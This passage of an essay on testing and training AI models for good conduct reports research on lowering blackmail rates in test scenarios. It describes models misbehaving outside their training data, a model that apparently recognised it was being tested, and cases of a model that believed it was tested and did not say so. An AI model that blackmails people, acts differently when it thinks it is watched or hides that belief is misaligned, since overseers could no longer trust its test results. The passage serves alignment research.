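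To get better reasoning, the researchers added an instruction about ethics to the prompt when generating the answers, then removed the instruction before training. The model's actions in the transcripts were acceptable with or without it, so the explanations must have made much of the difference.

The advice dataset was much less like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to advise. It produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on it also did best on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios had reduced misconduct on the tests but not on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted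 to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not trained on such scenarios.

The last row of the table gives the result without the final revision, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this revision, the advice reduced misconduct by only 3 points, even though it differed from the test. The experiment is therefore at least as strong evidence for the value of good explanations as for the value of broader data.

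The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, none of which resembled the tests. A large, carefully made set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on open questions about values and in the blackmail test, which suggests that they hadn't just memorised it. But models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

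Varying details that seemed irrelevant also helped. The researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety chats and varied the background instructions more. Performance on the three tests then improved faster during reinforcement learning. The benefit of the constitution documents also remained after further reinforcement learning focused on harmlessness. All these results come from one company's models, mostly its small and medium-sized ones.

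Lindsey, from the same company, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's overall judgement, not a measured failure rate. It is compatible with the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, in which some training carried over widely and some didn't. Those experiments offer no reliable way to predict which training will carry over without testing it.

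### What a held-out test of conduct needs

Testing a model on randomly held-out training scenarios would only show how it handles cases similar to those it trained on. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, points out that test cases can differ from the training data to varying degrees. For a network trained to recognise forks with three to five tines, a familiar fork from a new angle is an easy test, a fork with six tines is harder, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is harder still. The essay places most current tests of AI behaviour near the easy end of this range. By the same reasoning, a good test of conduct should vary both the decisions a model faces and their circumstances.

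The test must also stay out of training and model selection. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining had ended before the blackmail scenario became public, so those models couldn't have read about it, but later models may have. They also compared many datasets by their scores on the same three tests, which slightly inflates the winner's score, so the separate audit is better evidence that the advice dataset works. Automated research makes this problem more pressing. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude trained models to improve on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misconduct and found a successful method for each. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for misconduct in real use, and that it did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

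Developers also need to test the grader. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with a model that predicts which answers people prefer. This worked worse than selecting examples in which another language model had confirmed the refusal, probably because the preference model was inaccurate in such situations. If developers use the same faulty grader in training and testing, they won't detect the mistakes it introduced during training.

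Tests of conduct, unlike tests of arithmetic, have the further difficulty that a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's tests but had realised it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues instead attribute the model's low blackmail rate to training on similar scenarios. Both explanations may be right, since such training could also teach a model to recognise a test.

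Realistic scenarios make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, but testers also need a way to detect when it does. Reading its written reasoning isn't enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numerical values in words and another to reconstruct those values from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

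Finally, serious misconduct may be too rare for a small test to reveal. If a model shows no misconduct in 1,000 independent scenarios, the result rules out only misconduct rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar situations.
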